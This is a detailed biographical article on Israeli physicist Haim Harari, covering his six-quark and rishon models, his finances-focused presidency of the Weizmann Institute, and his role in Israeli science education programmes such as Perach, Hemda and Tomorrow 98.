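# Haim Harari: particle physicist, Weizmann Institute president and Edge essayist

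## Training and research in particle physics

Haim Harari (born in Jerusalem in 1940) is an Israeli theoretical physicist. He named the top and bottom quarks, proposed a model in which all matter consists of two kinds of particle, and was president of the Weizmann Institute of Science, a basic-research institute in Rehovot, from 1988 to 2001. He helped build much of Israel's science education and wrote short essays for Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers answered an annual question. Most of the record of his career comes from his own website, which the Weizmann Institute hosts. The site includes several claims that he was first, and at least those about physics can be checked against papers from the time.

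Harari published his first paper at 21 and received his doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1965. He then went to California as one of the first postdoctoral fellows of the new Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC). In 1967, at 26, he became a tenured associate professor at the Weizmann Institute, the youngest ever according to the institute's *CV Summary*. He became a full professor three years later.

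Harari changed subject about every five years, by his own account in the Weizmann Institute's *Particle Physics Contributions*. He began with symmetries, the mathematical patterns physicists use to sort particles into families. From 1968 he worked on duality, the idea that two pictures of a collision between strongly interacting particles, one in which they briefly fuse and one in which they exchange a third particle, describe the same process. His "duality diagrams" drew both pictures with the same quark lines. The early work on duality led others to string theory. Harari's last subject was neutrinos, which he studied from 1985 until the presidency ended his active research. He won the Weizmann Prize (1973), the Rothschild Prize (1976) and the Israel Prize (1989) for his physics.

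The work that people still cite him for falls in between: a scheme of six quarks in 1975, and the rishon model of 1979.

### Quarks, leptons and generations

An atom consists of electrons around a nucleus of protons and neutrons. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks, whose electric charge is either +2/3 or −1/3 of the proton's. Two up quarks and one down quark make a proton (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), and one up and two downs make a neutron. There are six kinds of quark. The strong force binds them by acting on a property called colour, which has three possible values and is unrelated to ordinary colour. The colours cancel out in every particle detected so far, and nobody has seen a quark on its own. Hadrons are particles made of quarks.

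Leptons are the matter particles that are not affected by the strong force. They include the electron and its neutrino, which has no charge and almost no mass. Like quarks, leptons come in six kinds. Every quark and lepton has an antiparticle of opposite charge; the electron's is the positron.

The twelve particles fall into three generations, each with two quarks and two leptons. The first contains the up and down quarks, the electron and its neutrino, which are enough to account for ordinary matter. The second contains the charm and strange quarks, the muon (in effect a heavy electron) and another neutrino. The third contains the top and bottom quarks, the tau (in effect a still heavier electron) and a third neutrino. Nobody knows why the charges repeat exactly from one generation to the next while only the masses change.

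According to the same Weizmann Institute page, Harari coined this use of "generation" in his lectures at the Les Houches summer school in 1976. The text of those lectures, *Beyond Charm* (1976), has section headings on a "first generation" essentially known since 1935 and a "second generation" complete by 1975. He also used the word in the title of a 1977 talk, *Three Generations of Quarks and Leptons*.

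### Six quarks

Until November 1974, three quarks (up, down and strange) accounted for every known hadron. Then experimenters found a particle called ψ at 3.1 GeV (a GeV, a billion electronvolts, is roughly the mass of a proton) and soon another at 3.7 GeV. Both lasted far longer than expected for their mass. A broader bump appeared at 4.1 GeV. The favoured explanation was charm, a fourth quark of charge +2/3 that theorists had proposed a decade earlier. Harari found charm theoretically attractive but thought it disagreed with the data, above all the measured value of a number called R.

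When an electron and a positron annihilate, the energy can come out as hadrons or as a pair of muons, among other things. R is the rate of the first divided by the rate of the second. The annihilation produces any pair of charged particles at a rate proportional to the square of their charge. A muon's charge is 1, so each kind of quark adds its own charge squared, and adds it three times over, because it comes in three colours:

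R = 3 × (sum of the squared quark charges)

For the up, down and strange quarks this gives 3 × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 2, which agrees fairly well with the measurements at low energy. But above about 4 GeV, the measured value rose to around 5. A charm quark adds only 3 × 4/9, which brings the total to 3⅓.

In *A New Quark Model for Hadrons*, Harari (1975) therefore proposed three heavy quarks instead of the charm scheme's one. He called them top, bottom and right, with charges of +2/3, −1/3 and +2/3 respectively. They add 3 × (4/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) = 3 to R, bringing it to 5.

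Harari had not simply picked the charges to fit. In a longer paper of May 1975, *An Analysis of a New Quark Model of Hadrons*, he examined which sets of three new quarks were consistent with the data. The symmetry of the older quarks required the new ones, or else their antiquarks, to have charges z, z − 1 and z − 1, so that R = 2 + 3[z² + 2(z − 1)²]. This gives R = 4 for z = 2/3 and R = 5 for z = 1/3. He rejected z = 1, which also gives 5, because it implies mesons of fractional charge. The rates at which the three ψ particles decay into an electron and a positron provided an independent test. For the third particle, z = 2/3 implied a decay width of about 21 keV and z = 1/3 about 7 keV, while the measured width was 4 ± 2 keV. Both tests favored z = 1/3, but Harari still called the model "certainly an interesting exercise in model building" and only "possibly" correct.

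It was wrong. By the summer of 1976 experimenters had found the charmed particles, and the ψ family turned out to be a charm quark bound to its own antiquark. Most of the excess in R had another source, which Harari discussed in the Les Houches lectures. SPEAR, the electron–positron collider at SLAC, had by then recorded more than 100 events in which an electron and a muon of opposite charge emerged and nothing else was detected. The natural interpretation was that each collision had produced a pair of new leptons, now called taus, each with a mass of about 2 GeV, which then decayed. A lepton of charge 1 adds one unit to R, which raises the charm prediction from 3⅓ to 4⅓. The measured value was then about 5.5, with an uncertainty of 20 per cent, so the remaining gap was not a serious problem. In the spring of 1975 Harari had attributed to quarks an effect that came partly from a lepton and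 partly from the imprecision of the measurement.

He had already replaced the model by then. In August 1975, he gave a review talk at an international conference at Stanford. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Haim Harari Predicted Existence of Top Quark In 1975* (1994), he presented the picture that physicists now accept, with six quarks and six leptons. The new model included the charm quark, dropped the "right" quark, and transferred the names top and bottom to a third pair of quarks.

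The 1976 lectures include an argument that six leptons require six quarks. The theory of the weak force (the force behind radioactive beta decay) gives meaningless infinite answers unless certain contributions from quarks and leptons cancel. In the simplest version of the theory, they cancel only if the charges of all the particles add up to zero. A pair of quarks contributes 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) = +1 and a pair of leptons contributes 0 − 1 = −1, so there must be equal numbers of quark and lepton pairs. If there is a third charged lepton with its own neutrino, there must also be a third pair of quarks. The argument does not depend on mass, so it could not be used to predict how heavy those quarks would be.

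Harari was not the first to propose six quarks, though his website describes him as "the first to propose a model of six quarks and six leptons". In 1973 the Japanese physicists Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa had shown that the theory could include CP violation, a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter in some weak decays, with six quarks but not with four. Harari did not cite them in the spring of 1975, when he wrote that his model differed from all previous schemes known to him. In 1976 he credited them and worked through their result, which is that a theory with N pairs of quarks has (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 free quantities that can produce CP violation. This gives none for two pairs and one for three.

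Kobayashi and Maskawa had argued from quarks, though, and the evidence for a fifth lepton came only in 1975. The claim about combining six quarks with six leptons is narrower and much stronger. The combination was still a proposal at that stage. A year after the Stanford talk, Harari continued to use "the standard model" to mean four quarks and four leptons, and he called the third generation "possible".

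Physicists discovered the bottom quark in 1977. The top quark took far longer to find because it is about forty times heavier. Experimenters at Fermilab, near Chicago, reported the first signs of it in 1994 and announced its discovery in 1995. The model of spring 1975 had given the two quarks equal masses. Some physicists preferred the names "truth" and "beauty", but Harari's names, "top" and "bottom", became standard.

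### The rishon model

By 1979 the list of supposedly fundamental particles had grown to include at least five quarks, each in three colours, and five or six leptons. Harari (1979), in *A Schematic Model of Quarks and Leptons*, thought it "simply unlikely" that more than twenty building blocks could all be fundamental. The repetition of the generations and the neutrality of the hydrogen atom also looked to him like signs of a deeper structure. The atom is neutral because the charges of three quarks exactly cancel the charge of one electron, although nothing in the properties of quarks and leptons themselves relates these charges.

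Other theorists had already proposed preons, hypothetical particles inside quarks and leptons. Harari's differed in having neither colour nor flavour (the property that distinguishes one kind of quark from another), whereas earlier preons carried one or the other from the start. He proposed just two, T with charge +1/3 and V with charge 0, and called them rishons, from the Hebrew for "first" or "primary". The letters come from *tohu va-vohu*, the "unformed and void" state of the world in the second verse of Genesis. He also suggested a plainer mnemonic based on their charges, T for "third" and V for "vanishes".

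Rishons have spin ½, like quarks and leptons. Only an odd number of spin-½ particles can combine into another spin-½ particle, so the simplest such composite has three rishons.

| Particle | Rishons | Charge | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positron | TTT | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = +1 | 1 |
| Up quark | TTV | 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 = +2/3 | 3 (TTV, TVT, VTT) |
| Anti-down quark | TVV | 1/3 + 0 + 0 = +1/3 | 3 (TVV, VTV, VVT) |
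| Electron neutrino | VVV | 0 | 1 |

Replacing each rishon with its antirishon gives the antiparticle, so an electron is three anti-Ts, and a down quark is one anti-T and two anti-Vs.

Two Ts and a V can be ordered in three ways, and Harari identified these orders with the three colours of the up quark. TTT has only one order, so the positron has no colour and is not affected by the strong force. In this scheme, colour is the arrangement of rishons inside a quark, and individual rishons have no colour.

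In a hydrogen atom, the proton contains two up quarks, which supply 4 T and 2 V, and one down quark, which supplies 1 anti-T and 2 anti-V. The electron supplies 3 more anti-T. The total is 4 T, 4 anti-T, 2 V and 2 anti-V, so the charges cancel and the atom contains as much antimatter as matter. Harari noted that the same could be true of the whole universe, which at the level of atoms appears to contain hardly any antimatter.

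The up quark, down quark, electron and neutrino make up one generation of particles. If each quark is counted once for each of its three colours, the generation contains 6 each of T, V, anti-T and anti-V, so its charges must add to zero. The theory of the weak force depends on this cancellation, which would look like a coincidence without the model. The model also permits two up quarks to turn into a positron and an anti-down quark, since TTV + TTV and TTT + TVV contain the same rishons. Protons could therefore decay, as they could in several other theories of the time.

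Michael Shupe independently proposed the same scheme. His paper immediately follows Harari's in *Physics Letters*, and physicists often call the scheme the Harari–Shupe model.

The model did not explain what holds the rishons together, as Harari admitted in the abstract and again in the last sentence. He could not explain why TTT can exist freely while TTV is found only inside hadrons, why combinations of two rishons and an antirishon are not seen, or why there are no quarks and leptons of spin 3/2, although three spins of ½ can add up to that. He also could not derive any masses.

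Żenczykowski (2018) raises a further difficulty in *The Harari-Shupe Observation without Preons*. Rishons of spin ½ are fermions, and identical fermions cannot be told apart. A state of two Ts and a V has to combine the different orders in a prescribed way, so it is hard to see how TTV and TVT could count as separate particles.

Harari and Nathan Seiberg, then a graduate student, tried to supply the missing force in *A Dynamical Theory for the Rishon Model* (Harari and Seiberg, 1981). They gave the rishons a second colour-like charge, hypercolour, which also has three values. Only hypercolour-neutral combinations can exist freely, just as only colour-neutral combinations of quarks can. Three rishons or three antirishons can be neutral, but two of one and one of the other cannot, which rules out the unwanted combinations. The new charges also rule out spin 3/2 for leptons. In their model,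 the weak force is a residual effect of the hypercolour force, much as the slight attraction between neutral atoms is a residual effect of the electric force.

In this version the rishons also carry ordinary colour, with T and V carrying opposite forms of it, so colour no longer comes from the order of the rishons. This solved the problem with identical fermions but removed the most elegant feature of the original model, and Harari and Seiberg conceded that the scheme was somewhat less economical.

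The main objection to the model concerns mass, and hypercolour alone did not resolve it. By 1979, experiments had shown that quarks and leptons behave as points down to at least 10⁻¹⁶ cm. By the uncertainty principle, a particle confined to so small a space has a momentum corresponding to an energy of about 200 GeV. Three rishons in such a space should therefore weigh hundreds of thousands of times more than the electron they are supposed to form, which has a mass of 0.0005 GeV.

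In *The Rishon Model*, Harari and Seiberg (1982) took an answer in principle from the Dutch theorist Gerard 't Hooft. The answer assumes that rishons have no mass. A massless particle of spin ½ spins either along its direction of motion or against it, and the two sorts enter the equations separately. This separation is called chiral symmetry, and a mass would break it by mixing the two sorts. If enough of the symmetry survives when the rishons bind, the composite cannot acquire a mass either, however violent the motion inside it.

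With the ordinary strong force, the only comparable force physicists know, the symmetry breaks, and the proton ends up with a mass typical of the force that binds it. With colour and electricity switched off, the equations for rishons become identical to those for six massless quarks under the strong force. Harari and Seiberg listed three "sensible" assumptions about that case which together would make every composite heavy and rule out the model. They conjectured that at least one was false, and wrote that a reader who believed all three "need not continue reading beyond this point". In their closing pages they still could not explain why the symmetry should survive, which they counted as one of the model's two main difficulties. The other was that the carriers of the weak force, which are also composites in the model, came out too heavy without some further explanation.

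Harari returned to the idea of a deeper layer of matter in his Edge essays. According to his website, there is no evidence that quarks and leptons are composite and none against it. The first half of that statement is plainly right. In 1981 he and Seiberg hoped that indirect effects might appear within a decade if the energy scale of hypercolour lay between a thousand and a million GeV, but none did. The ATLAS and CMS teams at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva have since searched for structure inside quarks and leptons. By the early 2020s they had found no sign of it up to scales of at least 10,000 GeV under most assumptions, which corresponds to distances about fifty times shorter than the limit Harari quoted in 1979.

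Some discoveries would have ruled out the model, and Harari and Seiberg named a few, such as a lepton with fractional charge or an extra bottom-type quark without a top-type partner. None has been found. But no collider limit can rule out the model, because it does not fix the energy scale of hypercolour and its defenders can always raise that scale. They had already done so when the absence of proton decay pointed to a scale of around 10⁸ GeV, thousands of times beyond what the collider has tested. Raising the scale strengthens the old objection that the electron is far lighter than the natural scale of the force that binds it. At 10⁸ GeV it is some 200 billion times lighter, and the model depends on a symmetry that nobody has shown to survive.

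According to the website, there is also no successful alternative explanation of the pattern. Żenczykowski has proposed an alternative in which the charges of quarks and leptons still add up in thirds, exactly as in Harari's table, but the thirds come from the geometry of position and momentum rather than from smaller particles. He says other physicists have mostly ignored it.

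## President of the Weizmann Institute, 1988 to 2001

By 1979, when he published the rishon model, Harari had run the Weizmann Institute's graduate school for six years. That year he became chairman of the Planning and Budgeting Committee, which divides Israel's public funding for higher education among its institutions. He served two terms, until 1985.

The committee distributes everything the government spends on universities, colleges and basic research. It can also stop a university from opening a new faculty or department on grounds of cost or national need. During Harari's terms, inflation ran between 100 and 400 per cent a year. At 400 per cent, a fixed sum loses more than half its value in six months, and the committee had to update its budgets every week.

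The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Main Activities in Science Policy and Management*, a page of Harari's website, lists many things the committee started in those years, including a university computer network described as "second only to the USA", the country's first veterinary school and the first forecast of how many graduates each profession would need. The committee used that forecast to expand some schools, notably in engineering and computer science, and shrink others. According to the page, this expansion laid the foundation for much of Israel's high-tech industry. Military research and Soviet immigration also helped that industry grow, so the committee's contribution is hard to judge.

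Harari could decide how to divide the money, but he could not prevent cuts to the total. As chairman he warned that without constant support the universities would be in a "most sorry situation" by 2000, according to JTA's *Weizmann Institute President Says Future of Israeli Science Is Uncertain*. The Hebrew University's deficit reached $30 million in 1985, his last year in the post. The university's head blamed drastic government cuts, among other causes, according to JTA's *Hebrew University on the Road to Recovery Says Schools Head*.

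### Thirteen years in figures

Harari became president of the Weizmann Institute in December 1988. In his final *President's Report* (Harari, 2001), a speech to the board of governors, he compared the institute with what it had been when he took over. The endowment in the table is money that the institute invests permanently, spending only part of the return.

| | 1988 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 188 | 196 |
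| Non-scientific staff | 1,286 | 1,073 |
| Annual budget | $88 million | $185 million |
| Endowment | $129 million | $580 million |
| Yearly royalties | $1 million | $59 million |

Harari deliberately kept the number of professors almost constant so that new money would provide more for each research group instead of creating more groups. In the Weizmann Institute of Science's *An Interview With Prof. Haim Harari*, from about 1993, he refused to divide resources equally and promised everything possible to the very best groups. Although the total barely changed, about 100 of the 196 professors had received their posts during his term, while a similar number retired.

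Harari cut spending on non-scientific staff. An endowment of $1 million produced $50,000 to $60,000 a year to spend, which was also the average cost of a non-scientific employee. He therefore counted each post as equal to a gift of $1 million, and a committee used that figure when it reviewed every position. He called these cuts the one secret of the institute's financial success. They saved perhaps $12 million a year, only about an eighth of the growth in the budget. He did not say whether outside contractors took over any of the work.

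Research grants that scientists won from outside bodies also reduced the demand on the institute's own funds. By 2001 these grants paid for 303 more people than in 1988, nearly all of them graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, while the institute paid for 152 fewer. The timing also helped, as most of the scientists and students who joined in Harari's first five years came from the former Soviet Union.

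In 1989 the institute had a deficit of almost $50 million, more than half its annual budget. Over $30 million came from operating losses in earlier years, over $10 million from the development budget, and almost $10 million from an operating shortfall in Harari's first year. By 2001 the institute had cleared the whole sum, including loans that its American and European fundraising committees had taken out on its behalf.

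The financial recovery was not steady. In the interview of about 1993, Harari reported four balanced budgets in a row. Yet in 1993–94 the staff gave up a percentage of their pay "to save the Institute", as he put it in 2001. He did not give the percentage or the cause. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Financial Highlights* (1999) describes 1997/98 as the third year of surplus after a "financial crisis". There was evidently a second crisis in the middle of his presidency, which he mentioned in his final report only when thanking the staff.

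Harari allowed for inflation of about 30 per cent when he described the budget's growth, but American consumer prices rose by nearly half. The budget therefore grew by about 40 per cent in real terms, rather than the 60 per cent his allowance implies. The endowment of $580 million includes $80 million in signed pledges that donors had not yet paid and $50 million that donors kept and invested themselves, under contracts to pass on the income. The institute held the remaining $450 million.

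Harari also announced that the institute had raised "just a billion dollars" in gifts. He himself disclosed that this total includes the same $80 million of pledges and $140 million spent on fundraising. Without them it comes to $780 million, still a very large sum for an institute with fewer than 200 professors.

His breakdown suggests that the endowment grew only through new gifts and that the institute spent the investment returns, though he did not draw that conclusion himself. About $320 million of the gifts went into the endowment in cash. Added to the $129 million it held in 1988, that makes $449 million, almost exactly what the institute had in hand in 2001, after thirteen years in which stock markets rose strongly.

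### Where the royalties came from

The royalties came through Yeda, a company founded in 1959 to patent and license the institute's inventions. They were still $11 million a year in 1997, so most of the increase happened in Harari's last four years. In the interview of about 1993, he gave higher figures for the early period. He said Yeda's income had risen from $5 million to $12 million, but the $12 million included research grants from industry.

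Harari ranked the institute third in the world for royalties, behind Columbia University and the University of California. His list included only American institutions apart from his own, and it compared their 1999 income with Weizmann's income from what seems to be a later year. Florida State University was $2 million behind Weizmann. The exact rank therefore means little, but the income was exceptional for the institute's size. Columbia earned $89 million but did six times as much research as Weizmann.

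Most of the money came from three products, according to *The President's Report 2004* by Harari's successor, Ilan Chet: the multiple sclerosis drugs Copaxone and Rebif, and an encryption card that lets only paying subscribers watch satellite television.

All three inventions were older than Harari's presidency. Yeda's *Technology Transfer from the Weizmann Institute of Science* records that Yeda filed the first patent on Copaxone in 1971 and licensed the drug to the Israeli company Teva in 1987. American regulators approved it only in December 1996, which helps explain why the royalties came so late in Harari's term. Yeda applied for the encryption patent in 1986 and licensed the method in the early 1990s. Rebif is a form of interferon beta, a protein that the Weizmann biologist Michel Revel had studied since the 1970s.

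Under Harari, the institute became more persistent in collecting royalties. He said that it had fought three major legal battles and won them all, and that a third to a half of its royalties would otherwise have gone to companies that "tried to pocket our intellectual property". He estimated that the fights were worth $20 million to $30 million a year by 2001. He did not name the opponents. The Israeli business newspaper Globes describes one arbitration, with Teva over Copaxone, which the institute won. According to Globes' *Yeda earns $50-100m annually* (2013), Yeda had a reputation for "legal hardball", which some people thought was bad for business. Yeda's chief executive disagreed.

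Nobody outside the institute seems to have published an assessment of Harari's presidency as a whole. The nearest thing is a criticism by the State Comptroller of Israel (2004), the country's public auditor, of how the institute handled its commercial income. The Comptroller found that the institute had moved most of this money directly into a development fund without showing it as income in its accounts. The institute's published breakdown of income for 1997/98 indeed has no line for royalties. The Comptroller also asked whether a body so heavily engaged in commerce should be exempt from tax on the profits. Chet reported the same year that the tax authorities had confirmed the exemption.

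Harari insisted that commerce came second. His first recommendation to the new administration was to remember every morning that Weizmann was an institute of basic research, which is done for understanding and without a product in view. His third was to exploit its inventions aggressively. The history of Copaxone gives some support to the idea that these two aims go together. American approval came twenty-five years after the first patent, longer than anyone choosing projects for their royalties would have waited.

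As evidence of scientific quality, Harari compared Weizmann with ten leading American universities by how often other scientists cited each institution's papers between 1995 and 2000. In physics only Harvard and Rockefeller were ahead of Weizmann. In biology Weizmann was ahead of four of the ten, including Berkeley, and in mathematics it was behind all of them. Harari warned that the measure was rough and said he was sure Weizmann was not better than Stanford in physics. The comparison also covers years when the royalties were mostly still small, so it cannot show whether large royalties change what scientists choose to study.

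### The goal of independence

Harari's last recommendation was that the institute should try to become financially independent, because he did not know how long the government would go on supporting it. He illustrated this with a projection. Each year the institute would add $25 million from Yeda and $35 million in gifts to the endowment. It would spend 5 or 6 per cent of the fund and reinvest a further 4 per cent of return. Starting from the $500 million that excludes unpaid pledges, thirteen years of this give, in millions of dollars:

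500 × 1.04¹³ + 60 × (1.04¹³ − 1)/0.04 ≈ 833 + 998 ≈ 1,830

This is close to the $1.8 billion he projected for 2014, the amount he said complete independence would require. He must have meant independence from the state, because spending 5 or 6 per cent of $1.8 billion provides $90 million to $108 million a year. That is about half the 2001 budget, similar to the 53 per cent of the institute's income that the government supplied in 1997/98.

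The plan's weak point is inflation, which Harari set at zero "as a mathematical exercise". Spending 5 or 6 per cent and reinvesting 4 requires a return of 9 or 10 per cent a year. He called this realistic because American endowments had done better, but their returns included inflation. Prices rose by about 2.3 per cent a year between 2001 and 2014. At that rate, and assuming gifts and royalties keep pace with prices, the plan produces about $1.5 billion in 2001 money. This leaves the fund almost a fifth short, although Harari said that inflation would not make the result "drastically different".

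The endowment nevertheless passed his target. A total for 2014 is hard to find because the Planning and Budgeting Committee did not make institutions publish full accounts. Globes obtained the institute's accounts through a freedom of information request, and its article *Weizmann Inst reaps huge pharma royalties* (2017) put the portfolio at 9.5 billion shekels, about $2.7 billion at the time. Harari's target of $1.8 billion was by then equivalent to about $2.5 billion. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Investment Management at Higher Education Institutions* (2021) puts the part of the portfolio held in the United States at about 11 billion shekels in 2019.

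Royalties probably account for much of the difference. The institute received almost 8.5 billion shekels in six years, of which nearly 3.5 billion went to the inventors. The remainder comes to more than $200 million a year, compared with the $25 million Harari had assumed.

The institute did not become financially independent of the government, which still provided a third of its operating budget in 2017/18, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science. The State Comptroller of Israel (2021) found in the full Hebrew report that the American portfolio paid the institute about half a billion shekels in the following academic year, or 23 per cent of its income. The institute had reached the sum Harari named, but it had also grown, and it spent its endowment income in addition to state funding.

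### The endowment trust and the Austrian institute

Harari stayed involved with the endowment after he left office. In 2002 he co-founded Weizmann Global Endowment Management, a trust in New York, and he chaired its management committee until 2022. Mandy Moross, a financier and major donor, was also a founder and ran the investment committee, according to Hayadan's *New chairman of the board of directors of the Weizmann Institute*.

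The trust pools the money of the institute and its fundraising committees abroad, which previously invested separately. It is the general (managing) partner in a partnership formed in November 2002. The institute and the committees share seats so that neither side can take control, and each can withdraw its money with notice. By 2017 more than 60 per cent of the portfolio was in assets not traded on public markets. The State Comptroller of Israel complained in 2021 that the Planning and Budgeting Committee, which Harari had once chaired, had never examined how its investment rules should apply to this fund.

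In 2006 Austrian scientists asked Harari to help create a basic-research institute near Vienna, modelled largely on Weizmann. According to the Weizmann Institute's website, he chaired the international committee that designed the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, helped prepare the law that established it and led the search for its first president. He had the responsibilities of an acting president from December 2006 until the computer scientist Thomas Henzinger took over in September 2009, and he chaired the executive committee of the institute's board until 2020. In 2019 the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading science journals, ranked Weizmann second in the world and the Austrian institute third, after adjusting for size.

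## Science education in Israel, from Perach to the Davidson Institute

Harari began working on school science as a graduate student. In 1957 a group of physicists at MIT had set out to improve physics teaching in American high schools, partly by writing a new textbook. One of them, Uri Haber-Schaim, later spent a sabbatical at the Weizmann Institute, where his former classmate Amos de-Shalit was head of nuclear physics. The two started a similar curriculum for Israel, including a Hebrew translation of the textbook. In 1963 de-Shalit recruited several physics teachers to survey what Israeli high schools were teaching, and Harari, then 22, joined this "Rehovot Group".

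According to the Weizmann Institute's *pre college science education*, the institute's first project for schools was a physics course that Harari taught to selected primary-school teachers in 1964–65. WeizmannNow's *Science for All* (2011), a feature for the institute's American supporters, calls his course the first teacher training in Israel. That cannot be literally true, because teachers' colleges existed there before the state was founded.

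In 1968 de-Shalit founded the institute's Department of Science Teaching, where scientists and schoolteachers worked part-time writing physics, chemistry and mathematics textbooks and teachers' guides, running courses and developing laboratory equipment. The Ministry of Education adopted their curricula for schools across the country. De-Shalit died in 1969, aged 43, and Harari took over the department in 1970. Harari became dean of the graduate school in 1972 and chaired the ministry's physics curriculum committee from 1973 to 1978.

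### Perach

Perach is a national scheme in which university students mentor disadvantaged children in return for a scholarship covering up to half of a year's tuition. A student meets one child twice a week for two hours, often at the child's home. They do homework together and may also play football or go to a museum. Schools usually choose the children, and coordinators pair them with mentors. Each coordinator is a student and former mentor who supervises about 50 mentors.

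Accounts of how Perach began differ. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Main Educational Activities*, a page of Harari's website, he established it in 1974 with Rony Attar, a graduate student in computer science. According to Perach's own history, Attar began alone in November 1972 and sent the Ministry of Education a plan for large numbers of students to tutor children. Harari joined in April 1973 and named the project Perach, which means "flower" in Hebrew and is also an acronym for "tutoring project".

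The Weizmann Institute's *Expanding Horizons* (1997) describes an earlier episode, in which Attar and his wife Ruthie picked up two young hitchhikers one rainy night who had run away from boarding school. The couple drove them back, stayed in touch and helped them with their homework. In 1972 they asked Harari how to do the same on a large scale. He approached university heads and government ministers, and Perach officially opened two years later with 20 volunteers.

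These accounts are compatible if 1974 is the date of the official launch. The idea and the first pilot were Attar's, so he was the founder in the ordinary sense, and he ran Perach as a volunteer for its first six years. The Weizmann Institute credited the Attars with the idea in 1997, when Harari was its president. Harari turned Perach into a national scheme by giving it a permanent home at Weizmann and persuading the government to adopt it in stages, and he chaired its national council for about forty years.

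In 1982 the scholarship was formally linked to an increase in university tuition fees. Perach's history calls Harari "instrumental" in this, and he was well placed to help as chairman of the Planning and Budgeting Committee. Students could now earn back part of the higher fees by tutoring, which presumably made both the increase and the scheme easier to accept.

The pilot had about a dozen tutors. By 1997 Perach was reaching 45,000 children. According to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Israeli mentorship program Perach navigates wartime challenges as it marks 50 years*, it now normally has 24,000 mentors a year and about 40,000 children and teenagers. It pays out 150 million shekels ($40.5 million) in scholarships, about 6,000 shekels per student. Most of its funding comes from the Council for Higher Education. In the 2023–24 school year it recruited 23,000 mentors, despite the war that began in October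 2023.

Only 8 per cent of Perach's mentors drop out, which its national director, Alon Galron, attributes mainly to the scholarship. Mentoring's effect on the children is harder to establish. Galron says Perach's own research has found that a relationship of trust leads to better results at school, but he gave no figures. Schools pick children who are struggling, and some of them would recover without a mentor, so a convincing test would have to compare mentored children with similar children who had no mentor.

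### Hemda

In the late 1980s Harari wrote a report on the future of Israeli science education for Yad Hanadiv, the Rothschild family's foundation in Israel. He recommended that each city teach advanced physics and chemistry in a shared centre, according to the *Video-Guide to Physics Teaching for New Teachers* from the Trump Foundation, an Israeli education charity unrelated to the American president. Hemda, in Tel Aviv, was the prototype. The initiative began in 1987, according to Harari's website, and he chaired the board for twenty years.

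Most Tel Aviv high schools send their pupils to Hemda for these two subjects at the highest level of the school-leaving examination. Seventeen schools used the centre in 2011, and it had about 1,400 pupils in the mid-2010s, or roughly 80 per school. With two subjects and two or three year groups, each school would have perhaps 15 or 20 pupils in a class. Few schools can justify a well-equipped laboratory and a specialist teacher for so few pupils. By sharing a centre, schools can fill the laboratories all week and offer full-time jobs to teachers with a master's degree or a doctorate in science.

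Philanthropists and the city share the cost. In 2013 the Weizmann Institute opened a second centre on its own campus, which teaches physics to pupils from Rehovot and neighbouring Nes Ziona. The steady enrolment shows that schools find the arrangement useful, but not that pupils learn more than they would at a good school with its own laboratory. Examination results alone could not settle this, because Hemda's pupils have all chosen the hardest courses.

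### Tomorrow 98

Harari's report for Yad Hanadiv also provided a basis for a much larger project. In 1991 the minister of education appointed a national panel under Harari to draw up a plan for mathematics, science and technology in schools. Its 1992 report, "Tomorrow 98", was named after the year of Israel's fiftieth anniversary.

The best figures on its results are in *פרוטוקול מס' 23 מישיבת ועדת החינוך והתרבות* (1999), the minutes of a November meeting of the education committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Yaffa Vygodsky, who ran science and technology education at the ministry, first explained what the panel had wanted to change. Schools had taught science and technology separately. Younger pupils had nature study and then a little physics, chemistry and biology, while technology had grown out of vocational classes for teenagers not admitted to academic schools. The panel wanted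 every pupil to learn science and technology as a fourth basic "language", alongside Hebrew, English and mathematics.

The panel made 43 recommendations. The most important was to create a combined subject, "science and technology", which would start in kindergarten and take up six hours a week in junior high school. Pupils would then specialise in one scientific or technological subject. The plan also included new teaching materials, retraining for teachers, shared laboratories and one computer for every ten pupils.

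The government adopted the plan in 1993. According to Harari's website, three ministers in a row accepted it in full and the ministry "largely implemented" it between 1992 and 1997. In 1998 a new minister, who "did not think that science education was a priority", abandoned significant parts of it. Vygodsky gives figures for how much of the plan had been carried out by late 1999.

| Level | The new subject | Equipment from the ministry |
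|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | Taught in about 70% | Science kits in 3,100 of 7,547 |
| Primary school | Taught in 98% of Jewish and 90% of Arabic-speaking schools | Full or partial laboratories in 1,516 of 2,063 |
| Junior high school | About 60% of the programme developed; six weekly hours not yet granted | New laboratories in 320 of 583 |
| High school | Specialisation as planned not yet introduced | None since 1993 |

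The computer programme had reached 1,316 of about 3,200 schools. The national lottery had built 61 of a planned 82 local centres for science and the arts, a project Harari had also helped to start. Universities and the ministry had produced about 400 new textbooks and other teaching materials. This was a great deal of work in six years, but "largely implemented" is too generous. The totals for equipment cannot have been much higher in 1997 than two years later. Even the success in primary schools was partly due to a curriculum that the ministry had started before the panel reported and then adapted.

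The evidence for a sharp cut is stronger. The ministry's budget for activities in science and technology education fell from 192 million shekels (about $50 million) in 1998 to 56 million in 1999, although the committee's chairman, Zevulun Orlev, thought some of the money might have moved to a separate line for equipment. A parents' representative, Shai Lachman, said the national science teaching centre, whose board Harari had chaired, had lost more than half its budget in one year. He also said Harari had resigned as head of the ministry's senior committee on science and technology education. Earlier in the meeting, a ministry official had said the budget for developing curricula would return in 2000 to its previous level.

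Vygodsky blamed most of the gaps on a lack of money, though some would have been cheap to fill. The 4,447 missing kindergarten kits, at 2,000 shekels each, would have cost about 9 million shekels. Hanna Winick, the inspector for the new subject, said that even with a full budget she could not have retrained all 4,500 junior high teachers, because no college had ever taught the combined subject and hardly anyone could train them. Some schools also lacked the wiring for computers or the space for laboratories. Local councils had to pay for much of this, which favoured richer towns, and one member of parliament pointed out that some Arab villages had no electricity.

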